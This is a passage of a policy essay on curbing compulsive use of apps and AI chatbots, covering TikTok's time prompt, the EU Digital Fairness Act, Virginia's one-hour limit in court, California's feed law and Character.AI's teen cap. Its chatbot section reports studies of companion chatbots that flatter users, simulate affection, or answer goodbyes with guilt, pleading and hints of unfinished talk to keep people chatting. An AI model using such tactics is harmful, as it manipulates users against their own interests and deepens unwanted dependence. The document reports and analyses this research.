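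### TikTok's own test of a soft cap

In 2023 TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18, who could enter a passcode to continue. The limit reduced average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107, according to internal TikTok documents quoted in a lawsuit by the US state of Kentucky and reported by the American broadcaster NPR in October 2024.

The 1.5-minute fall was a reduction of 1.4%. A hard cap of 60 minutes a day would have kept the average at or below 60, cutting use by at least 48.5 minutes. The prompt's reduction was about 3% of that minimum.

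NPR also reported that TikTok judged the tool partly by whether media coverage of it improved public trust in the company. TikTok replied that the complaint quoted misleading passages and took outdated documents out of context. The figures reached the public through an opponent in court, and it is hard to know how precise they are without the length of the test or the number of users. The average could also hide a larger effect on a few people. If one user in twenty had cut back by 30 minutes and nobody else had changed, the average would have fallen by the same 1.5 minutes.

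Even so, this is fairly strong evidence against this particular prompt, which appears when the user is already absorbed in the feed and takes a few seconds to dismiss. The Danish teenagers who had to choose a time for each session cut their use by 31%. That trial had no untreated group, but the gap between 1.4% and 31% is large enough to suggest that soft caps vary widely in strength.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

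The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) lists addictive design among the problems it addresses, along with manipulative interfaces ("dark patterns"), influencer marketing and unfair personalisation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

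The Act would bring endless feeds under consumer law, which is mainly about buying things. Someone scrolling a free app buys nothing, so a company might argue that consumer law doesn't protect her. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal addresses this by stating that continuing to use a service counts as a "transactional decision". Consumer law could then apply if a feature unfairly distorts her decision to watch another clip.

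Article 17, which covers addictive features, would require companies to let adults switch off any feature designed to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or that the company could reasonably foresee would encourage it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 (2026), in *欧盟围堵算法成瘾*, adds notifications unrelated to the user's own activity. A user could turn off alerts about videos she might like, but would presumably still be notified when a friend replied to her.

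The clause on AI concerns systems that simulate a human relationship to keep people interacting. A homework assistant that sounds hurt when a student logs off could stop doing so and still help with homework. It is less clear what a product sold as a companion would still offer without the simulated relationship, since that is why people use it.

For minors, the proposal concentrates on spending in games. Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the main rules. (A loot box is a package with random contents, which makes a paid one resemble a bet.)

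| Game feature | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| In-game currency | Company must show the real-money value | Off unless a parent approves |
| Paid loot boxes | Company must disclose the odds and let players disable them | Ban |
| Paying to win or to progress faster | No ban | Ban |

The proposal also relies heavily on a separate bill to protect children online, the KIDS Act. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these two proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that create duties.

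Vulnerable adults may gain less than the Commission's language suggests. Sibony and colleagues welcome the recognition that personal circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make people vulnerable. But the text quoted by the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog requires the circumstance to be "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A recent bereavement might qualify, but probably not the ordinary tiredness of the woman who loses eighty minutes to her short-video app at ten in the evening.

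In its impact assessment, the Commission estimates that consumers would gain €13.7 billion a year, including the value of lost time. According to 北京商报, it also estimates that the rules would prevent €88.4 billion in economic losses between 2025 and 2035, or €8 billion to €9 billion a year, and impose recurring compliance costs of €678 million a year. If the estimates of benefits are comparable, lost time accounts for the other €5 billion or so of the consumer gain, which is about €11 a year for each of the EU's 450 million people. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overusing six apps costs American users about $80 each a year. The Commission's estimate looks modest by comparison, though it counts only losses that the rules would prevent.

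On these figures, the benefits are about twenty times the recurring costs. But the figures cover the whole Act, including its rules on subscription traps and fake low-stock warnings, so they don't show that the off switch alone is justified. The compliance costs probably also leave out the advertising revenue platforms would lose if people watched less.

### Too weak or too vague?

The Commission considered requiring companies to turn attention-maximising features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects, citing the Commission's own consultation, in which 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted these features to stay off unless the user opted in. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks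 because it leaves out respondents who opposed action altogether.

The choice is also hard to reconcile with the case against Meta, in which the Commission wants autoplay and infinite scroll off by default. If both the findings and the proposal stand, infinite scroll would be off by default for Instagram users, but users of smaller apps would have to turn it off themselves.

The new rules might cause the same problems as cookie banners. Domínguez de Olazábal expects confusing settings and repeated questions, followed by complaints that Brussels has ruined the internet. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, likewise warns that one of the rules could become the next cookie banner.

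The proposal contains some protection against this. It would ban repeatedly pressing people to reverse a decision, so an app could not ask every evening whether the user wants autoplay back on. Article 29 would also prohibit interface designs that undermine compliance with the digital fairness rules, which should cover a switch hidden six menus deep. Much would depend on enforcement, because a company can make a setting unattractive without fully hiding it.

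ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, thinks the whole category is a mistake. Its head of European tech, Patrick Grady, argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder, that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use might cover books and television.

The first point is mostly right, but the proposal doesn't depend on a diagnosis. The third is stronger, because "excessive" has no obvious threshold and a gripping novel can also keep a reader up late. Still, a company can switch off autoplay without changing the film, whereas making a novel less gripping would mean changing the book. The test that Allcott and colleagues propose would also help here, since few readers would ask in advance for a less gripping novel.

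### Can someone who can't stop use an off switch?

Mbioh sees a contradiction in relying on switches at all. The argument is directed at the Digital Services Act, whose preamble describes design features as things that may "cause" or "stimulate" addictive behaviour. Mbioh reads this as behaviourism, the theory that outside stimuli and rewards shape what people do, much as Skinner's rats learned to press a lever for food. In practice, platforms respond to the Act mainly by offering optional settings. This creates a dilemma:

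- If the features have conditioned users so thoroughly that they can't disengage, an optional setting won't help, because it requires the self-control that they have lost.
- If users can calmly decide to change the setting, the features do not control them, and the reason for regulating those features becomes much weaker.

Mbioh adds that governments don't rely on willpower alone to protect people from other addictive products. They impose age limits on gambling and restrict where shops may sell tobacco.

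Mbioh's argument applies better to the Digital Fairness Act's off switch than to the recent findings under the Digital Services Act. Mbioh wrote before the Commission told TikTok and Meta to change their basic design, and such a change doesn't depend on users' willpower in the same way an off switch does.

The natural reply is that self-control varies from moment to moment. At breakfast, the woman decides to stop at ten that night and turns off autoplay, although she will want to continue when ten o'clock comes. It is consistent to say that she is free enough to use a switch in the morning but not to stop at night. The American trial supports this reply, because most people who were offered limits set them.

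But she can also turn autoplay back on. In the earlier example of present bias, continuing to watch at ten o'clock is worth 1 unit more to her than stopping, so she will turn it back on unless the effort outweighs that unit. The trial reduced this problem by delaying any change to a limit until the next day. A switch that works instantly in both directions would let her reverse her earlier decision that evening. It would still help people who forget that autoplay is off or can't be bothered to look for the setting, though I expect it to help people with mild habits more than people with strong cravings.

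Mbioh anticipates a softer version of the theory, in which features influence people without controlling them, and asks why anyone should then treat them as a serious risk. The two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues suggests an answer. Suppose that without autoplay the woman's impulsive self carries on after 80% of clips, and with autoplay after 90%. Her expected overrun rises from 4 clips to 9. Autoplay does not compel her to watch any particular clip, yet it more than doubles the unwanted part of her evening. (The percentages are invented, but the overrun always rises steeply when the chance of carrying on is already high.)

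The charge of behaviourism also rests heavily on the preamble's wording that design "may cause" addictive behaviour. That wording can leave room for loneliness, temperament and other factors. Smoking may cause cancer, for example, although most smokers never get lung cancer and other factors affect who does. Governments can also trust people and protect them at the same time. Norway requires gamblers to set their own loss limit but also imposes a maximum, which protects some of those who would set theirs too high.

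The reply about changing moments is weaker against Mbioh's other argument, about people who use social media to cope. Someone who scrolls every night because she is anxious or has nobody to talk to may want the feed as much at breakfast as at ten at night. She would then have no calmer moment in which to turn it off. If a regulator turned off autoplay for her, she would still be anxious or lonely. Mbioh therefore supports default-off settings, which the European Parliament called for in 2023 as a "right not to be disturbed", but expects larger gains from mental health care, community programmes and more secure housing and work.

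## Virginia's one-hour limit and the American courts

Virginia has adopted a protective default like the ones Mbioh supports in Europe, but it limits time instead of switching off features. Senate Bill 854 (SB 854) requires social media platforms to limit users under 16 to one hour a day unless a parent changes the limit. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and a federal judge blocked enforcement eight weeks later. The state says platforms had declined to comply, so nobody knows how the limit would change teenagers' use. The lawsuit is about whether an American government may ration time on social media at all.

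### What the law requires

The Code of Virginia's *Social media platforms; responsibilities and prohibitions related to minors* sets the limit at one hour per day for each service. A parent can raise or lower it by giving "verifiable parental consent". Platforms must use "commercially reasonable methods" to find out who is under 16. The law's example is a neutral age screen, which is usually a form that asks for a date of birth without hinting at which answer lets the user in. A platform can't make its service worse or more expensive because of the limit, and consent gives a parent no special access to the child's account.

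This cap is stricter than TikTok's 60-minute prompt because a teenager can't dismiss it herself, but it applies to each platform separately. Virginia says that teenagers spend an average of nearly five hours a day on social media. A girl who divides five hours evenly among five apps would never go over the limit, while a boy who watches 90 minutes of YouTube and opens nothing else would lose the last 30 minutes. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, separate caps stop platforms from competing to be more addictive, but under-16s in one state are probably too few to affect how a company designs its product.

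The law covers services on which people create profiles, list their connections and post content for other users. It exempts interactive games, and services that consist mainly of "news, sports, entertainment, ecommerce, or content preselected by the provider". Much of the lawsuit depends on these exemptions.

### The case so far

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, Google, TikTok and Reddit, sued in November 2025. In February, the Virginia Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Jay Jones Takes Steps to Keep Virginia's Children Safe* that the state would fully enforce the limit. On 27 February, Judge Patricia Tolliver Giles granted NetChoice a preliminary injunction, which stops the state from enforcing the law against NetChoice's members while the case continues. Virginia appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit.

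The state has twice asked that court to let it enforce the law in the meantime. The judges rejected the first request in April on procedural grounds, because Jones had not first asked Giles to suspend her order, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Reinstate Time Limits For Social Media*. They rejected the second on 24 August by two votes to one. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits* reports that the majority was one judge appointed by Joe Biden and one appointed by Ronald Reagan.

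The Fourth Circuit heard the appeal itself on 28 October. Law360's *4th Circ. Judge Sees 'Big Brother' In Va. Social Media Limits* reports that one judge told Virginia's lawyer the law had a "Big Brother atmosphere" and suggested that the injunction should stand. The appeal still appears to be undecided as of early December 2026.

### Why the judge blocked the limit

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech, and American courts test restrictions on speech at two main levels. A law that treats speech differently according to its subject must pass strict scrutiny, which very few laws do, because it must be the least restrictive way of achieving a compelling aim. A law that regulates the time, place or manner of speech regardless of subject faces intermediate scrutiny, so it must serve an important aim and not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

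Giles accepted most of Virginia's claims about harm in the *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2026). She found that infinite scroll, notifications and "likes" lure users back, that minors are especially susceptible, and that the state has a compelling interest in protecting them. NetChoice had not challenged the state's main evidence, a declaration by a paediatrician, so the injunction does not depend on the scientific dispute over whether social media is addictive.

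Giles applied strict scrutiny because of the law's exemptions. As she read them, a site devoted mainly to sport has no time limit, but one devoted to most other subjects does. The law also treats videos chosen by a company more favourably than videos posted by users. Virginia had told her that binge-watching the children's cartoon *Bluey* does not raise the same mental health concerns as "doomscrolling on Instagram". Giles took this as an admission that the state was favouring one kind of speech over another.

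She also found the limit too broad. A 15-year-old could not watch a church service on YouTube for more than an hour without a parent's consent, but could watch an equally long religious programme on a streaming service. Adults would have to prove their age before using sites they have a right to use. She thought Virginia had less restrictive options, such as advertising existing parental controls or encouraging parents to restrict phones at home as schools do in class.

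Virginia replied that parents weren't using those controls. Giles answered that the legal question is whether a less restrictive alternative exists, not whether the law would work. But whether something counts as an alternative depends partly on whether it would work. In the American trial by Allcott and colleagues, most participants set limits, but only after the researchers had given them a tool and guided them through it, which gives some reason to doubt that advertising would be enough.

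Giles also found the limit too narrow because it exempts games, even though gaming disorder is better established as a diagnosis than social media addiction. This is a fair criticism of the policy but probably a weaker legal argument. Virginia points out that a state can deal with one problem at a time, and NetChoice accepts that intermediate scrutiny has no separate rule against laws that cover too little. The exemption for games may therefore matter much less if the Fourth Circuit decides that strict scrutiny was the wrong test.

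### Virginia's case for a parental default

*Opening Brief of Appellant* (Virginia Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the limit as a setting that parents can change, not a ban. A teenager who wants more than an hour has to persuade a parent only once. During the permitted hour, she can watch or post whatever she likes. The state contrasts the limit with laws elsewhere that stop children from opening accounts.

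The state also argues that a one-hour default changes platforms' incentives. Platforms earn more when children stay longer, so when use is unlimited by default, they have a reason to make parental controls hard to find. Under a one-hour default, a platform that wants more of a child's time needs a parent to find the control and raise the limit, so it has a reason to make the control simple. This is a clever use of the profit motive, though it might lead platforms to flood parents with messages urging them to raise the limit.

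Virginia argues that the law would place little burden on companies, since NetChoice says its members already offer parental controls. TikTok has a 60-minute default limit for young users. Meta, a NetChoice member, publicly supported the bill, and its representative told legislators that the bill resembled what Instagram already did for teenagers.

The state reads the disputed list of exemptions differently from Giles. It argues that news, sport and the other items are only examples of material "preselected by the provider", so the law exempts a sports broadcaster, which chooses what to show, but not a social network where people discuss sport. On that reading, the law distinguishes between types of service rather than subjects, and only intermediate scrutiny applies.

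Finally, Virginia says NetChoice hasn't shown what the law would do in practice. NetChoice challenged the law "on its face", meaning it wants the courts to block the whole law rather than only particular uses of it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said courts hearing such challenges must examine the full range of situations a law covers. NetChoice offered no figures for how long Virginia's children spend on each platform or how many parents would change the limit.

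The missing figure for how many parents raise the limit also matters to Virginia's argument. If nearly all of them did, the law would barely burden speech, but it would also offer little protection. If hardly any did, it would stop many teenagers, whether they were scrolling compulsively or watching something they valued. The law can offer substantial protection with little burden on speech only if parents are good at telling these cases apart, and the state's own expert says that some parents are addicted to social media themselves.

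### NetChoice's case for minors' access to speech

NetChoice's *Appellee's Brief* (2026) relies most on *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, a 2011 case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. The Court said that minors have substantial free speech rights. It accepted that a state might enforce a ban parents have already set, for example by requiring a concert promoter to turn away children whose parents have forbidden them to go. But it rejected the idea that a state can impose the ban itself and let parents lift it. Giles used the same distinction against Virginia.

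NetChoice objects that the limit treats all content on a platform alike, so an hour of celebrity gossip counts the same as an hour of advice on university applications. It also notes that some parents aren't available to consent to more time and some teenagers won't want to share the information that consent requires. The law appears to cover TrevorSpace, an online community for LGBTQ people aged 13 to 24. A 15-year-old who has not come out to her parents might find it particularly hard to ask them for more time there.

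The trade association NetChoice also warns that Virginia's reasoning could let a state limit podcasts and page-turning novels, since they can be as hard to put down as social media. On its website, it quotes its lawyer Paul Taske, who says that Virginia can't force people "to read a book in one-hour chunks".

Unlike a novel, a feed chooses what comes next by predicting what will keep a particular reader engaged. Virginia can't rely much on that difference, because SB 854 doesn't mention recommenders. The law covers Dreamwidth, a blogging site with no mobile app and no infinite scroll, but exempts Disney+, which has autoplay, and the gaming platform Roblox, which recommends games by algorithm. NetChoice's best argument is that the state blames particular features for the harm but regulates services whether or not they have them. NetChoice adds that a teenager could spend all 24 hours on social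 media without permission by changing apps every hour.

The two sides also disagree about age checks. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify their users' ages, and Virginia argues that checks for social media are no more burdensome. NetChoice replies that the Texas law keeps minors from material they have no right to see, while Virginia's law restricts speech that both minors and adults have a right to see.

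The burden on adults depends on how platforms check age. A date-of-birth form takes adults a few seconds, but a 13-year-old can type a false year. Asking for identity documents makes the limit harder to evade but requires adults to give up more privacy. China chose strict checks, and some minors still got round them by using a relative's identity. Virginia is unlikely to enforce the limit reliably against teenagers while placing only a trivial burden on adults.

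### California limits the feed

According to NTD's *Virginia Law to Limit Teen Social Media Use to 1 Hour Daily*, Virginia's bill originally would have banned addictive feeds and infinite scroll for users under 18, but the House of Delegates rejected that version. California has passed a law closer to the rejected version.

Stanciuc (2026), in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*, describes California's SB 976, which stops platforms from showing minors a feed based on their past behaviour unless a parent consents. The law also sets a default limit of one hour a day on the feed, and by 2027 companies must assess whether each user is a minor. Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block key parts of the law. On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila refused because he thought their free speech challenge was unlikely to succeed.

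The companies relied on another part of the *Moody* decision, which treats a platform's choices about what to allow as protected expression. Davila agreed that content moderation can express a view, since a company that removes posts promoting self-harm has made a value judgement. But he held that a company expresses no view about cats when it shows a user cat videos because an algorithm predicts she will watch them. He called such a feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests.

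His description fits the predictions in a recommender's usual scoring formula, but people at the company choose the weights. If they counted thoughtful comments for more than watch time, they would arguably be expressing a view about what a good feed is. A feed is also an inaccurate mirror, since people often keep watching things they would rather not see more of. That inaccuracy probably helps the state, because it is a reason to regulate the feed but doesn't make the feed any more expressive.

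### Why courts may treat time and ranking differently

A cap on time stops people from speaking and listening. When the hour is up, a 15-year-old in Virginia can't finish watching the church service, read a friend's post or publish her own. A law that only stops a platform from personalising her feed leaves the same posts available for her to find herself. It restricts the company's method of predicting what will hold her attention, which in Davila's view doesn't express anyone's message.

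A rule about ranking also fits the alleged harm more closely. A site that lists posts by date has no personalised feed to change, so a law like California's requires little of it. SB 854 applies the same one-hour limit to that site as to TikTok. Lawyers call this question of fit "tailoring". It resembles the economic objection that caps block wanted use along with unwanted use.

This doesn't make every time limit unlawful or every rule about features safe. Davila left California's one-hour default in place, although that limit applies only to the feed, not the whole service. As Virginia's lawyers mention, another federal appeals court in 2025 treated a California rule about "like" counts as content-based. Davila and Giles also sit under different appeals courts, and neither has given a final judgment.

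Rulings on other states' laws may help Virginia. In October 2026 the Eleventh Circuit allowed Florida to enforce its restrictions on children's accounts, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*. An earlier ruling in that case treated the law as content-neutral because it applies to platforms with features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. Virginia relies heavily on that ruling, but its own law doesn't define platforms by those features.

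The Eleventh Circuit's ruling on Georgia's law is more directly useful to Virginia. Georgia requires a parent's consent before anyone under 16 can open an account. The judges ruled against NetChoice on 15 October because it had not given them enough information to weigh the law's lawful uses against its unlawful ones, as Reason reports. NetChoice had not supplied a full list of its members that the law covers. Virginia makes the same complaint about NetChoice, so the Fourth Circuit could lift the injunction without deciding whether a time limit violates the First Amendment.

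In June the Sixth Circuit also ruled in favour of Ohio, which has a similar consent law. *Netchoice stories*, by Masnick and Gellis, includes a sharp criticism of the decision as the product of a moral panic. Ohio and Georgia require consent before a child can use a platform at all, whereas Virginia requires it only after an hour. It would be odd if the stricter laws survived and the milder one did not, and the Supreme Court might eventually have to settle the question. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has already written that a similar law in Mississippi is probably unconstitutional, although the Court let the state enforce it for the time being.

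### Making companies pay for harm

Lawsuits over harm put pressure on companies to change their designs without a legislature setting a limit. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user, K.G.M., in a case about the design of their products. A damages award compensates the person who sued, but it does not limit anyone's time on a platform or order a company to remove autoplay. However, a company that expects many similar verdicts may decide that a feature costs more than it earns.

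That expectation is now realistic. CNA's *US court rules Meta, other tech firms must face thousands of lawsuits* (2026) reports an August ruling that allows thousands of social media addiction claims to proceed. Days earlier, a judge in New Mexico found that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms the community. The judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health and to introduce youth-safety measures.

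The payment equals roughly one day of Meta's worldwide revenue and doesn't limit users' time or rewards. The order for safety measures could matter more in the long run, because a judge in a nuisance case can require product changes that apply to users who never sued.

Liability also does not address most overuse. K.G.M. had to convince a jury that the products had harmed her. Someone who loses eighty minutes of sleep to a video app has little basis for a lawsuit. A company could also reduce its legal risk by protecting the most severely affected teenagers without changing anyone else's feed.

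## Limits on time with AI companion chatbots

In autumn 2025, Character.AI, a chatbot company facing lawsuits from parents, limited open-ended chat with its characters to two hours a day for all users under 18, not just the worst affected. Within a month, it removed open-ended chat for them entirely.

A companion chatbot plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character in a conversation with no set end. It has no feed, so it lacks most of the features that the European Commission objects to on TikTok. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general assistants such as ChatGPT. A limit on companion apps alone would miss much of this use.

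### How a chatbot can encourage overuse

A recommender can only pick from existing items, whereas a chatbot writes each reply for a particular user, and agreeing with her is an easy way to please her. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk about a personal topic with three unlabelled chatbots, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging. The agreeable chatbot was the one that 54.6% of participants most wanted to keep talking to, and those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to.

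In a longer experiment, the same team split 1,364 Americans between the three chatbots and a group without one. After three weeks, people with the agreeable chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral one. They didn't spend less time with other people. The difference is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so this is only modest evidence that an agreeable chatbot makes friends and family seem less rewarding.

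Chatbots can also hold people's interest by simulating affection. Kirk and colleagues adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". This behaviour included expressing emotion, claiming experiences of its own and showing interest in a bond with the user. Each participant talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who used the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended (by 6 points on average), and their sadness grew faster over the month.

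Addiction researchers call this a separation of "wanting" from "liking". Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, the estimate was one more person for every 11. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sad to lose things they aren't addicted to. But the warm versions brought no measurable improvement in mental health or loneliness to offset the attachment.

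This can happen without anyone intending it, because companies usually train chatbots partly on which replies people prefer in brief, isolated conversations. In this trial, first-day ratings would have overstated the lasting appeal of warmth nearly threefold. Training on quick approval therefore has much the same weakness as ranking videos by clicks.

Some AI companion chatbots reply to a goodbye in ways that discourage the user from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes an audit of six companion apps in which a language model posed as a user, chatted briefly and said goodbye, 200 times on each app. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used guilt, pressure, a hint of something left to say or a similar tactic. The share was 59% on PolyBuzz, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, an app designed for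 wellbeing, produced no such replies. The audit doesn't show whether anyone at the companies designed these replies or whether the models learned to produce them in training.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults. After a 15-minute chat, participants sent a goodbye message and received one of six replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

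| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Further messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Hint of something left to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Role-played physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Complaint about an unanswered question | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Plea not to be abandoned | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

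Manipulative replies raised engagement up to 14 times, but even the strongest kept people for only about 82 extra seconds. The experimenters had also told everyone to say goodbye, so participants may have had no real reason to leave. It is more informative that curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra engagement. In a sample of people who kept writing, 75% repeated that they were leaving.

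### Does time with a chatbot cause harm?

The best-known trial of extended chatbot use comes from researchers at MIT and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomised two things:

- how people communicated with it: text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice
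- what they talked about: personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked

The study had nine groups, one for each combination of communication mode and topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. An earlier version of the paper reported several differences between the groups, but the current version reports no significant effect of either mode or topic.

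People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures. The researchers didn't randomise how long anyone used it, so lonely people may have talked to it more, although news reports often treat the result as evidence that heavy use is harmful. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and it had few dependent users: average dependence after the first week was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. It gives little support for a cap on time, but it isn't evidence against one.

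Justifying a cap requires evidence from a trial that varies the amount of use. In the strongest such trial so far, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, which appeared in November 2026, Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the main services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, about as small an effect as the bonus payments had on well-being in the phone trial by Allcott and colleagues. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and worked no less. Two weeks after the break, they were still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. Their mood and general well-being didn't change.

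These users turned to chatbots mainly for productivity rather than companionship. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and only about 3% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI, which may explain part of the effect. Asking for help would bring them into contact with people more often, but it has little to do with compulsion. The team also recruited only people willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most attached users.

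People who had held their accounts for longer benefited more from the break, but people who used AI for longer each day did not. In the one-day group, 26% did not complete the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this and got similar results, but differences in who dropped out could still explain part of such a small effect.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

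Outside experiments, loneliness and chatbot use seem to increase each other. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a 12-month study of adults in four countries. Lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company and may have become lonelier as a result. People with few friends may be most at risk. *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (Stanford HAI, 2026) describes lower well-being among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions. But *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes Chinese students with severe loneliness who became less lonely over five months of using Replika. A time limit could help some lonely people and hurt others, and nobody has yet tested one on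 regular users of companion chatbots.

### Character.AI's two-hour cap

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s on 25 November. Until then, they could chat for two hours a day at first, and the company told Fortune (2025) that this limit would "ramp down in the coming weeks". The cap was a way to wean teenagers off open-ended chat over 27 days, and the company never presented it as a safe long-term level of use. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters.

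Character.ai cited news reports and questions from regulators, including about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly", according to SiliconANGLE (2025). This is an unusual concession for a company. Most earlier criticism had concerned what the chatbots said, such as sexual or violent messages, which better filters could in principle fix. A concern that remains even with perfect filters is about the relationship itself. The company was also under pressure. BBC News' *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots* mentions several lawsuits by parents, including one over a teenager's death, and quotes a campaigner who thought the company was acting before regulators forced it to.

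To apply the limit, the company first had to identify which users were minors. Users had been entering their own date of birth, and the Welsh government's education site Hwb warned that this made it easy to give a false age. The new system began with an in-house model that estimates age from a user's interactions and other data, according to Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025). TechBriefly (2025) reported that the company would also use an outside service, Persona, and could require facial recognition or an identity document if those checks weren't enough. This approach spares most adults a document check, unlike China's rules for games, but it means the company analyses every user's conversations to find the minors.

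Some teenagers were distressed when Character.AI banned users under 18. One wrote on Reddit, "I cried over it for days." WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* quotes another who used the app for comfort when friends or a therapist weren't available. Posts like these show that some users were strongly attached, but not how many, since teenagers who didn't mind the ban had little reason to post.

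Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at Berkeley, supported the ban but warned that it could put some children at risk of self-harm. She says in KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* that children might feel as if a best friend had died, and that some suicidal behaviour has been associated with the abrupt loss of a companion. Robbie Torney of the non-profit Common Sense Media thought the time limits were better than stopping all at once, but wanted a slower reduction and direct links to clinicians. The company said it had consulted experts and given teenagers lists of other forums and mental health resources.

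Another worry was that teenagers would move to less safe chatbots. This is plausible, since many competitors are easy to download, but no one seems to have published figures on how many did. Character.AI also hasn't released data on how use or distress changed as the cap tightened. About 10% of its 20 million users were expected to leave, so the company missed a chance to learn from one of the largest reductions in chatbot use so far.

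### Break reminders

Other limits on chatbots are much softer. OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT in August 2025. They appear during long sessions, though OpenAI has not said how often, and users can dismiss them and carry on. California and China have since made reminders compulsory.

| | California's SB 243 | China's rules on human-like AI |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 15 July 2026 |
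| Who gets the reminder | Users the operator knows are minors | Users of any age |
| When | At least every three hours of continuing interaction | After two hours of continuous use |
| Other limits for minors | Measures against sexually explicit content | Time limits, alerts to guardians and no virtual partners or relatives |

The California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires the reminder to tell minors that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. This applies only if the operator knows the user is a minor, so a company that makes little effort to find out has to remind fewer users. Telling minors that the chatbot isn't human may also have little effect. Most people in the trial by Kirk and colleagues believed that AI isn't conscious, but the warm versions of the AI still increased their attachment.

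China's rules, which five agencies issued on 10 April 2026 (Latham & Watkins), go further. According to Just Security, Article 8 forbids providers from catering to users so excessively that they become emotionally dependent, and from emotionally manipulating them into decisions against their own interests. This might cover a chatbot that pleads with a user not to log off at midnight. An earlier draft covered attempts to leave more explicitly, requiring providers to offer a convenient way out and forbidding them from obstructing users who wanted to go (Mayer Brown, 2026).

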